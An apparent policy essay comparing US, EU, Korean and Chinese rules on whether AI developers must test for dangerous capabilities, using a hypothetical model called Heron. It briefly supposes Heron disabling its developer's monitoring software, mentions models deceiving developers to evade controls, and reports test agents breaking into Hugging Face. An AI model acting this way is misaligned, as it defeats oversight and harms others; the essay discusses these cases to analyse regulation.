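SB 53 separately requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but these reports do less to expose dangerous capabilities than the name suggests. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. None of Heron's three capabilities would count as an incident, even if everyone at Calder knew about them.

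A developer must report an incident within 15 days of "discovering" it, or within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Suppose Heron has been disabling Calder's monitoring software during ordinary internal work. If nobody reads the logs, Calder doesn't discover the incident and the 15 days never begin. Calder has then broken no rule, unless its framework commits it to reading the logs.

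New York's version is stricter. Its 72-hour period starts when the developer decides that an incident has occurred or when it learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. If an engineer at Calder has read the logs but a committee is still debating how to classify them, a Californian developer could argue that it has not yet discovered an incident. That argument would be much harder to make in New York. But the period still starts only after someone has learned the facts, and this provision does not require anyone to read the logs.

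### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its final amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shares SB 53's thresholds and much of its wording.

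One change is in the framework clause. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" the listed matters, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A promise of "appropriate testing" might satisfy California's law but not New York's. New York's wording makes a developer's promises easier to check, but doesn't require them to be more ambitious.

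New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services, paid for by developers, to administer the law. The office can write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting and publication requirements. It could plausibly make Calder publish the token limit on each test, but it probably could not order Calder to raise the limit, because the act does not mention additional testing. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The final version omits the outside audits included in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

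Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires a yearly audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. The rest of the law follows what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the same core template. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement identifying themselves and their owners. The framework and audit duties begin in January 2028.

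The independent audit in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is narrower than its name may suggest. It covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning the section on frameworks, model reports and related disclosures. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over the work. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

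Auditors may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require them to read the materials on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The act does not require auditors to test a model, and it does not specify whether "materials" includes access to one.

If Calder commits in its framework to runs of 50 million tokens and its logs show that every run stopped at 2 million, a competent auditor should catch the discrepancy. If Calder commits to only 2 million, the auditor has no deviation to report. An auditor with technical expertise might still recommend longer runs, but the act calls for recommendations on whether Calder complied with its framework, not on whether the framework requires enough testing.

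According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), California and New York both require a developer's framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risk. The firm reads this as requiring developers to state a commitment in their own words, not as ordering them to hire anyone.

Federal law does not require developers to search for dangerous capabilities. A 2026 executive order calls on them to cooperate voluntarily with federal cyber testing, according to CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access*. Bills in Congress that would go further have not become law.

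### Europe's duty to test

The EU's AI Act does require providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to look for dangers. Systemic risks are large-scale risks from the most capable models, for example to public health, public security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure.

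*Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires these providers to "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to identify and mitigate systemic risks. A provider that has run no tests is therefore in breach even if it has disclosed everything it knows. Providers must also assess systemic risks and their sources, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

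*Recital 114*, in the Act's preamble, calls for evaluations, particularly before a model first goes on the market, and allows internal or independent testing "as appropriate". Article 55 doesn't specify when the testing must happen, and a recital helps courts interpret the law but does not create a duty of its own.

The article has applied since August 2025. What it requires in practice depends mostly on the phrase "state of the art", which the EU explains in a separate document.

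#### What the Code of Practice asks for

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way of meeting Article 55. When its safety chapter appeared, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign is still bound by Article 55 and has to show by other means that it complies.

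A signatory begins by working out what to look for. As ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains, the Code names four categories of risk that need particular attention:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation of people

The signatory must also consider whether its model poses other systemic risks, and it writes scenarios of how each risk it identifies could lead to harm. This partly limits the search, as a criminal charge limits what a German court investigates, but a developer may have to add risks to the list.

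The developer then does the analysis, which involves collecting information that doesn't depend on the model, such as research literature and records of past incidents, and evaluating the model itself. In the open-ended part of the evaluation, testers look for unexpected behaviour and for the limits of what the model can do. The developer must complete the full assessment before the model goes on the market, and run lighter tests at chosen points during development.

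The appendix on evaluations deals with the fault in Calder's tests. Its standards cover whether a test measures what it claims to, whether the result holds outside the test, and whether someone else could reproduce it. Elicitation has to be good enough to keep the risk of underestimating the model low, and to match what realistic attackers could get out of it. The Code also tells developers to provide:

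- *Access*, including to versions of the model with the fewest safety measures, since a refusal to answer can hide an ability.
- *Time* to design the tests, fix faults in them, run them and analyse the results.
- *Staff* who combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question, such as biology or computer security.
- *Computing power* for sufficiently long runs and for repeating them.

The Code does not specify how many tokens a test must allow, but Calder would find it hard to defend a 2-million-token limit as state-of-the-art elicitation when Heron's score was still rising and anyone with a modest budget could run the model for longer. The Code addresses the capped test much more directly than anything in the American statutes.

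#### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

Signatories must have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarises two exceptions.

One applies if the developer can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the Code. The comparison relies partly on benchmark scores, so its value depends on whether the benchmarks measure the dangerous ability. The Firefox test clearly separated Mythos Preview from Claude Opus 4.6, but a developer that used only broader benchmarks might have seen a much smaller gap.

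The other exception applies if the developer can't find a suitably qualified evaluator. The developer must have made a real effort to find one, for instance with a public call, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Some such exception is hard to avoid while qualified evaluators are scarce. But it could leave the models that are hardest to test without an outside test, because few outsiders have the skills to test them.

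The results go mainly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Signatories send it a report on each model and publish a summary only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. A developer may have to search much more thoroughly in Europe than in California while telling the European public less.

#### The Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these requirements since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, it can demand documents from a provider and can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can evaluate a model if the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the EU's panel of independent scientists. For these evaluations, it can request access through the provider's software interface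 or by further technical means, including source code. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Unlike German prosecutors, the Commission has a power and not a duty to investigate, so nothing obliges it to examine every new model.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

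### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also imposes a duty to search. Article 32 applies to AI systems whose training compute exceeds a threshold the government sets by decree. Their operators must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout each system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The article is brief, and the ministry's detailed rules largely determine how thorough the assessment must be.

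The penalty is small and indirect. The ministry can investigate a breach and order the company to correct it, and a company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government also said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines.

China has required assessments since 2023, but mostly not of dangerous capabilities. Its interim measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public, and they require providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. National standards specify how to test, with large banks of questions and minimum pass rates.

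Those tests mainly check a model's output for problems such as discrimination, breaches of privacy, and content that threatens state power or social stability. A developer could pass them without finding out whether its model can take over a company network. Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for stronger risk monitoring and assessment for AI, but they assign this task to the government and don't require developers to run any specific test. Still, China shows that a state can make testing before release routine, with numerical standards, once it has decided what developers should look for.

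### The rules side by side

| Law | What developers must disclose | What they must look for | Who sets the standard | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Framework; summaries of assessments and results; confidential summaries on internal use; incidents within 15 days of discovery | Whatever their own framework promises | The developer | $1 million per violation |
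| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California, with a framework "in detail"; incidents within 72 hours | Whatever their own framework promises | The developer; a state office can add reporting rules | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 (framework and audit from January 2028) | Much as in New York, plus a redacted audit report | Whatever their own framework promises | The developer; an outside auditor checks compliance | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
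| EU, AI Act, Article 55 (since August 2025; fines since August 2026) | Serious incidents; under the Code, a report on each model to the AI Office | Systemic risks, through state-of-the-art evaluation and adversarial testing | The Act, with the Code as a voluntary guide; the Commission enforces | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (since January 2026) | Results of risk management, to the science ministry | Risks throughout the life of systems above a compute threshold | The science ministry | 30 million won for ignoring a corrective order |
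| China, interim measures on generative AI (since August 2023) | Security assessment and algorithm filing, to the authorities | Mainly prohibited or harmful content | Regulators and national standards | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |

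## The case for requiring disclosure only

California, New York and Illinois all leave developers to decide how hard to look for dangerous capabilities. Politics explains part of that choice. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts that after the controversy over SB 1047, several state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability. Supporters of requiring only disclosure also argue on principle that the science of testing is too young for the law to prescribe tests, and that leading developers test their models anyway. They add that publication holds developers to their promises without burdening them much, and that a legal duty to test could grow into a requirement to get a licence before releasing a model.

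### How far its supporters go

Few people accept all of this, and fewer want the law to stop at disclosure. The free-market R Street Institute's *Statement for the Record* recommends less than the states already require. It says government can encourage transparency but should not mandate it rigidly.

*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal law, would require companies that have spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous three years to publish a safety framework. Each framework would have to include the company's capability thresholds, its test methods, the limits of those tests and the conditions under which it would stop training or releasing a model. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, would enforce the law. For three years, states could not impose new obligations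 on how developers build, test or release models in several areas, including the disclosure of capabilities and safety assessments.

The draft is stricter than California's law in one respect. It counts a model's first crossing of a dangerous-capability threshold as a critical safety incident, and it requires the company to commit in its framework to reporting such incidents on a timetable. If Heron had crossed a threshold in Calder's framework during its biology trial, Calder would have to report it. But Heron's ability to take over a network would stay hidden, because Calder would still choose how long to run the test.

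*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047, supplies much of the evidence for disclosure. It takes no position on any bill, however, and describes transparency as insufficient without assessment by outsiders. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and twelve co-authors, 2026), a follow-up to the California report, argues that SB 53 should not be the last step. Even Ball's block on state rules would lapse after three years, which the draft calls a "learning period".

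Most of these writers therefore favor requiring disclosure now and adding stronger duties later if the evidence supports them. Since doing this work, some of them have moved to companies that such laws would cover. Ball now works at OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report, is at Anthropic.

### Tests that a statute might freeze

Ball's draft would have Congress declare that prescriptive regulation is inappropriate while a technology is still nascent. Bommasani and colleagues give the scientific reasons. They call current evaluation techniques "nascent and ad hoc", find no common standard for measuring how much a model adds to what people can already do, and warn that exam-style tests may poorly reflect a model's abilities in real use.

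Writing such tests into law could make matters worse. Suppose the legislature had fixed the budget for network-attack tests at 2 million tokens, back when that seemed generous. Calder would have fully complied, Heron would have passed, and Calder could have cited the statute to anyone who asked why it hadn't tested further. Changing the number would take another bill. Critics of SB 1047 similarly feared, according to the Carnegie Endowment, that a coverage threshold nobody could update would end up catching routine models while missing smaller, more efficiently trained ones with worrying abilities.

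This is a good argument against putting particular tests in a statute, but a much weaker one against a general duty to test well. SB 1047 would have required reasonable care, and the EU's AI Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation. Both standards rise as the field improves, but a developer can't know in advance exactly what a court or regulator will accept.

Detailed rules don't always stay fixed. Bommasani and colleagues point to building codes, which specify the maximum height of a stair to the half inch. Officials constantly revise these codes as engineering advances, and builders still put up houses. But the codes came out of long trial and error, which AI testing has not yet had.

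Immature tests are a problem for disclosure too. The same report warns that readers may take a developer's pre-release results as an assurance of safety. Disclosure laws also contain details that can become outdated, such as SB 53's threshold for training compute. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling.

### Testing by choice

Solid evidence supports the claim that leading developers already test their models for dangerous capabilities. In 2025 several of them published unwelcome findings about their own models. Bommasani and colleagues quote OpenAI's warning that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. No American law required either company to run the tests or publish the results.

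Publicity might spread these habits. If every company has to describe its safety practices and outsiders check the descriptions, a company that does less than its rivals will attract scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues call this a "race to the top". Government has also given voluntary action some formal backing. In October 2026 the White House and some of the leading AI companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation and welcomes much of it, but thinks it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

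The trouble is that the habit has been patchy, even among the leaders. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, notes that most frontier developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily, "with notable exceptions". Publishing test results for each model proved harder to keep up, as four releases in 2025 show:

- DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released the weights of its R1 model in January without publishing any tests for dangerous capabilities.
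- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, labelled "experimental", and took about three weeks to publish a model card, the document in which a developer reports on its tests. Google later disclosed that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no safety report of its own, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July and published a model card only in August.

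A company that publishes no report may still have tested its model. An adviser to xAI said at the time that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders had no results to look at. The three American cases are therefore mainly evidence against letting companies decide whether to publish, and a disclosure law does much to fix that problem. Launching a model before publishing its model card, as xAI did with Grok 4, would now probably break SB 53, though that law still cannot make a company publish an assessment it never promised to carry out.

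DeepSeek's release of R1 is a harder case for both sides. Anyone could download the model, so nobody could recall it. But DeepSeek trained it with far less computing power than SB 53's threshold, so a duty to search that used the same threshold would not have covered it either.

The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues use, scored 14 major developers on what they voluntarily made public. They averaged 47 percent for disclosure about risks and 31 percent for disclosure about the measures they took to reduce them. One year's scores don't show whether publicity was already making developers more open, but these leave a lot of room for improvement.

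The race to the top also depends on somebody verifying the disclosures. Otherwise, a customer comparing Calder with its competitor would see that both companies test for network attacks, but might never notice that one allowed its model 25 times as many tokens as the other did. Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, makes the more general objection that somebody has to ensure that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest.

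### Cheap promises

Disclosure is inexpensive because, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, companies already produce for their own operations much of the information a transparency law would cover. It also saves the state money, because checking whether a company kept to its published framework takes less expertise than designing a test for biological weapons capabilities. The people who know the models best write the framework. Under Ball's draft, start-ups would be exempt from the duty to publish one because they spend too little to meet the threshold.

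History offers some support for requiring disclosure only. Bommasani and colleagues describe how tobacco and oil companies misrepresented their own research on smoking and the climate. Because the companies already had these findings, a rule requiring them to publish what they knew would have revealed a great deal without requiring any new studies. Bommasani and colleagues are careful not to attribute the same motives to AI companies.

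But disclosure costs companies little because they don't have to produce any new information, and this also limits its value. Bommasani and colleagues write that the value of transparency is "naturally limited by the information these developers have", and that developers alone cannot fully understand such a new technology. Tobacco companies had decades of research in their files, while Calder has only a log of runs that ended at 2 million tokens.

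The promises may also be weak. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, warns that providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards against which their own systems are measured. A framework that commits Calder to very little is easy to write, obey and enforce.

Hattingh examined the state bills of 2025, which let developers redact trade secrets from the frameworks they publish. If a company invented a fast new way to test a model, and a competitor could copy it from a one-line description, the company could lawfully remove the whole procedure from its public framework. The bills gave the state no clear process for contesting such a redaction. Hattingh proposes letting the attorney general challenge redactions and barring companies from withholding a trade secret that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk.

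Bommasani and colleagues suggest another way to encourage more testing under a disclosure regime. A developer that tests a model sufficiently before release and publishes a summary could be excused from some incident reporting afterwards. This would reward developers for searching for dangerous capabilities without requiring them to, although someone would still have to decide how much testing was sufficient.

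### From a test to a licence

A duty to search requires a standard for what counts as an adequate search, and someone to apply it. If officials apply it only after release, the model may already have caused harm. If they apply it before release, the developer has to wait for their approval, and the duty to search becomes a licensing requirement. Ball's draft rejects licensing as too static for a technology that changes this fast, and argues that ordinary lawsuits, in which courts decide whether a company took reasonable care, are a better tool.

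The worry has some basis. SB 1047 both required an assessment and forbade release if an unreasonable risk remained. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) raises the same worry about a newer proposal to require developers to evaluate their internal models before using them to build successors. Lorica is generally sceptical of new AI regulation and finds this idea more practical than most, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model was safe enough.

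Still, a law can require testing without making developers wait for approval before release, as the EU does for the most capable models. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model after release, but an American legislature could adopt the testing duty without that power.

Starting with disclosure does not prevent a slide towards stronger rules either. SB 53 had been in force for less than nine months when Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, and kill switches, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would combine basic transparency for all frontier developers with an outside judgement of whether the very largest have adequate safety practices, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains. Some supporters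 of disclosure would count this as success. Ziosi, for example, wants SB 53 to generate evidence for later policy. Those who support disclosure mainly to keep stronger rules away have less reason to be reassured.

At least one leading developer seems open to more than publication. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, lists transparency and independent oversight among the ways democracies can ensure that companies develop powerful AI responsibly.

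### Facts, opinions and the First Amendment

Supporters of disclosure can also argue that American courts may strike down anything more ambitious. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. According to Bommasani and colleagues' summary of the precedents, a disclosure rule is more likely to survive if the information is purely factual and uncontroversial and producing it is not unduly burdensome, and less likely to survive if it compels highly subjective statements.

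In Calder's biology trial, novices with Heron's help succeeded twice as often. That result is a fact, but experts could read the same trial and disagree about whether Heron creates a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing more than 50 people, which is a judgement. A law that made Calder publish that judgement would be easier to attack than one that made it publish the trial result.

The closest precedent is *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. A California law on children's privacy required online businesses to write reports on whether their services could expose children to harmful material, plan how to reduce the risk, and give the reports to the state on request. The court kept that requirement on hold. It reasoned that the state was making companies give opinions on a contested subject and act as its censors,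 and that keeping the reports out of public view did not fix the problem.

The court indicated, however, that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable, because its main objection was that the risk in this case consisted of children seeing lawful speech. Breaking into a company network is not speech, but a model's advice on growing a pathogen is closer to it, and a developer might argue that an assessment of that danger is an opinion about the harm words can do. No ruling on SB 53 has settled this question.

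In any case, the argument concerns what a company must say, and only indirectly what it must do. A state could order Calder to run Heron for 50 million tokens and report how many steps it completed. Running the test is conduct, and Calder would have trouble arguing that the number it reported was an opinion. The rule against undue burdens is a better objection to such an order, because new tests cost more than handing over old results.

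### Trade secrets

Publication can also destroy a trade secret, and the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation. Musser (2026) traces how this might apply to AI in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property. Monsanto had given regulators data about its pesticides while the law promised secrecy, and the Court held that the government could not break that promise without paying. Data that Monsanto submitted when the law made no such promise was not protected. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on disclosing cigarette ingredients, though the two judges in the majority gave different reasons.

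AI companies have more reason than most to bring such claims. Musser explains that copyright and patents protect little of what they make, so they depend on secrecy. Hattingh adds that the definition of a trade secret is broad enough to include even the fact that a developer has achieved a certain capability. If Calder discovered that Heron could take over a network, it might claim the discovery as a trade secret.

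xAI has put the theory to a court. In December 2025 it sued to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they train on. The complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI also argued that the law compels speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge faulted xAI for relying on generalisations and hypotheticals about the industry. The company had not shown that such general summaries threatened any actual secret.

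xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In July the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief argued that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems, and that transparency laws can break that hold. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a background page from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, expected a ruling by the end of the year and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply. The law remains in force in the meantime.

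A victory for xAI would have little direct effect on SB 53, because SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets. Hattingh sees a danger in letting them do so, because courts ask whether a company could reasonably expect its secrets to stay secret, and a law that always allows redaction helps to create that expectation. A mild disclosure law could therefore make a stricter one unconstitutional, which is a problem for anyone who supports disclosure as a first step.

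The takings argument is awkward for opponents of licensing too. Musser suggests that a state could reduce the legal risk by making disclosure a condition of some benefit, such as a licence to operate a model, though some scholars think this would also be unconstitutional. Musser also suggests that legislatures rely less on transparency and set numerical performance standards, which a company can meet without publishing its secrets. For example, Calder could run a required test on Heron and show the result to a regulator in confidence, without revealing anything to its competitors.

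## The case for requiring developers to search

Supporters of a duty to search argue that a developer can find a dangerous capability sooner and more cheaply than anyone else, and that it profits from a release while other people bear much of the harm, some of which is permanent. They also argue that whoever creates a risk should have to show that it is acceptable. American courts already apply similar reasoning to other products, and expect manufacturers to test what they sell even where no statute requires it.

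### The cheapest searcher

Calder could find out whether Heron can take over a company network more easily than an outside laboratory could. It already has the model, a mock network and staff who know how to get good work out of Heron, so it only has to let its existing test run past 2 million tokens. An outside laboratory would first have to get access to the model, build its own mock network and learn how Heron behaves. If nobody looked until after the release, every cautious customer would have to repeat that work, and attackers might find out first.

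Ramakrishnan (2026) observes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a few companies hold so much of the leading expertise and technology that society relies on them to an extraordinary degree to understand AI's risks.

Developers don't always notice problems first, however. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI was in the best position to find out, so its delay, if anything, strengthens the case for a duty to search. A developer may also lack some of the knowledge a search needs, for instance about biological weapons, but that is a reason to bring in people who have it as well, not to excuse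 the developer.

### Who profits and who gets hurt

Calder collects the revenue from Heron, but if a criminal uses Heron to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. A company that counts only its own gains and losses will therefore spend too little on testing.

Competition adds to the pressure. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* gives the example of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car look overcautious compared with its rivals.

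But a release can also benefit people who pay the developer nothing. When a company uses an AI model to fix its software, for example, its customers are safer even if they have never heard of the model. Ramakrishnan gives such benefits a lot of weight, and warns that very strict liability could lead developers to withhold useful abilities. That is a serious objection to laws that restrict releases, but a much weaker one to a duty to test, because the public gains from an accurate result whether it is alarming or reassuring.

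### Learning too late

People usually learn about a product's dangers from accidents. If a toaster catches fire, the manufacturer recalls it and fixes the design. A recall comes too late once people have downloaded a model or released a pathogen.

Most of the harm an AI model can do is not permanent. If a model gives bad tax advice, for example, its developer can correct it once customers complain. The argument from permanent harm therefore supports requiring developers to search for a short list of very dangerous capabilities, but it is a poor reason to make them test for everything.

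A developer would have to search more than once, starting while the model was still in development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, and thieves may steal a dangerous model before its release. Customers may also give a safe model new abilities after release. The Centre for Future Generations calls testing before release necessary but not sufficient.

### How courts made manufacturers test

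Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until 1969, when a lung disease caused by asbestos dust disabled him. At the end of a working day he blew the dust out of his nostrils by the handful. He knew it was bad for him, but he and his colleagues believed it dissolved in the lungs. He died before the trial. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a verdict against six manufacturers that had never warned him.

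None of the companies had tested what its product did to the people who installed it, and they argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers before about 1968. The court pointed out that doctors had been publishing on the disease since the 1920s, and it held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert, who would have read that research. It also said that a manufacturer "has a duty to test and inspect his product", must do more research when the danger is greater, and may not simply rely on others to warn of the danger.

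Borel's case is only partly about undiscovered dangers, since the companies could have learned a great deal from published research. But that research also shows how a poor search can mislead. In 1945 a survey of insulation workers in Navy shipyards found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. About 95 percent of the men had been in the trade for less than ten years, and asbestosis usually takes longer to appear. Twenty years later, another team examined 1,522 insulation workers and found signs of the disease in almost half of them, and in over 90 percent of those with more than forty years' experience. The Navy survey had the same fault as Calder's network test, which ended before the danger had time to appear.

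#### From "knew" to "should have known"

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out the modern rule in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Comment m to section 2 requires reasonable testing before sale and adds that a seller "is charged with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal". Restatements are not statutes, but courts often follow them, and Massachusetts's highest court quoted this comment in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1998).

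If manufacturers had to warn only of dangers they knew about, a company that ran no tests would have nothing to warn of. Under the "should have known" rule, a court decides what tests a competent company would have run and what they would have shown, then treats the manufacturer as if it knew the results. A company can therefore be liable for failing to warn of a danger it did not know about. Its best protection is to run the tests, so in practice the rule creates a duty to search. The police in Larry Youngblood's case had no such duty and ran little legal risk by leaving the clothing untested.

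In Florence Vassallo's case, the court applied the rule to a company that had done some testing. Vassallo received silicone breast implants in 1977. One later ruptured, and the silicone permanently scarred her chest muscles. The gel had passed toxicity tests lasting 7 and 30 days but failed one lasting 90 days. The manufacturer kept using the gel, and the court found no sign that it had ever repeated the 90-day test. The court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer.

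The same judgment limited the duty. Massachusetts had previously treated manufacturers as if they knew every risk of their products, even those no test could have revealed. The court abandoned that rule, reasoning that the law should aim to induce conduct that people are capable of. A manufacturer now has to warn only about risks it could reasonably have foreseen or discovered.

#### What an injured person has to prove

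In many courts, a plaintiff cannot win a case just by showing that a company failed to test its product. Bexis (2007), on a blog about drug and device law, explains the defence lawyers' view that a missing test injures people only if the company then sells something with a bad design, a manufacturing fault or an inadequate warning. In 2023 the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah cited rulings that New York law also recognises no separate claim for failure to test.

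The injured person may also have to show that the missing test would have revealed something useful. This can be very hard when the evidence has decayed or the product has changed. It may be easier with AI, because a model is a file that can be stored unchanged and run again. If Calder keeps a copy of Heron, an expert witness can run it for 50 million tokens after an attack and show the jury what Calder would have seen.

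Courts have also had to decide how much testing is enough. *Avoiding product liability claims* describes a case in which a federal appeals court held a manufacturer liable because it had done only a visual inspection and a spot check. According to the article, the vast majority of courts have ruled against manufacturers when the court could identify another test that would have exposed the defect. In Calder's case, a longer run would be such a test.

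### Whether the duty covers AI models

Courts have not settled whether AI models count as products. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida held, in a suit against Character Technologies, that a chatbot was a product, but other courts may disagree. Product liability also applies only to what a company sells or distributes. Ramakrishnan explains that it would not cover a model stolen from its developer or one that did damage while the developer was using it internally. It probably wouldn't cover a model that a developer gave away without a commercial motive.

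Negligence, the general rule that people must take reasonable care not to injure others, covers all of these situations. It also suits the way developers make models. In some product cases, a California jury has to consider whether a safer alternative design was feasible, which is an odd question to ask about a file of numbers that training produced and nobody designed. In a negligence case, the jury can ask how much testing a careful company would have done.

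Lawyers are already arguing over how thoroughly developers test their models. In a suit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had used ChatGPT, the complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly. Ramakrishnan looked for cases in which a developer argued instead that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none.

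Calder could not defend its 2-million-token limit just by showing that its competitors used the same one. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio receiver on board. Tugboats commonly went without one, but a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards for managing AI risks can likewise influence what a court considers reasonable.

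So the "should have known" standard very probably applies to AI developers, through negligence if not through product liability. The main gap is that courts impose a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If someone used Heron to cut off a hospital's power and patients died, the patients' families would have a much clearer claim than a firm whose only loss was a week's sales.

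### What lawsuits leave undone

If courts can already hold Calder responsible for what it should have known, a legislature might leave the matter to them. Ramakrishnan held a similar view in 2024, when he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for building on the law of negligence and similar wrongs. He thought direct regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he had concluded that they were emerging, and that developers "must be legally required to investigate" the risks they create.

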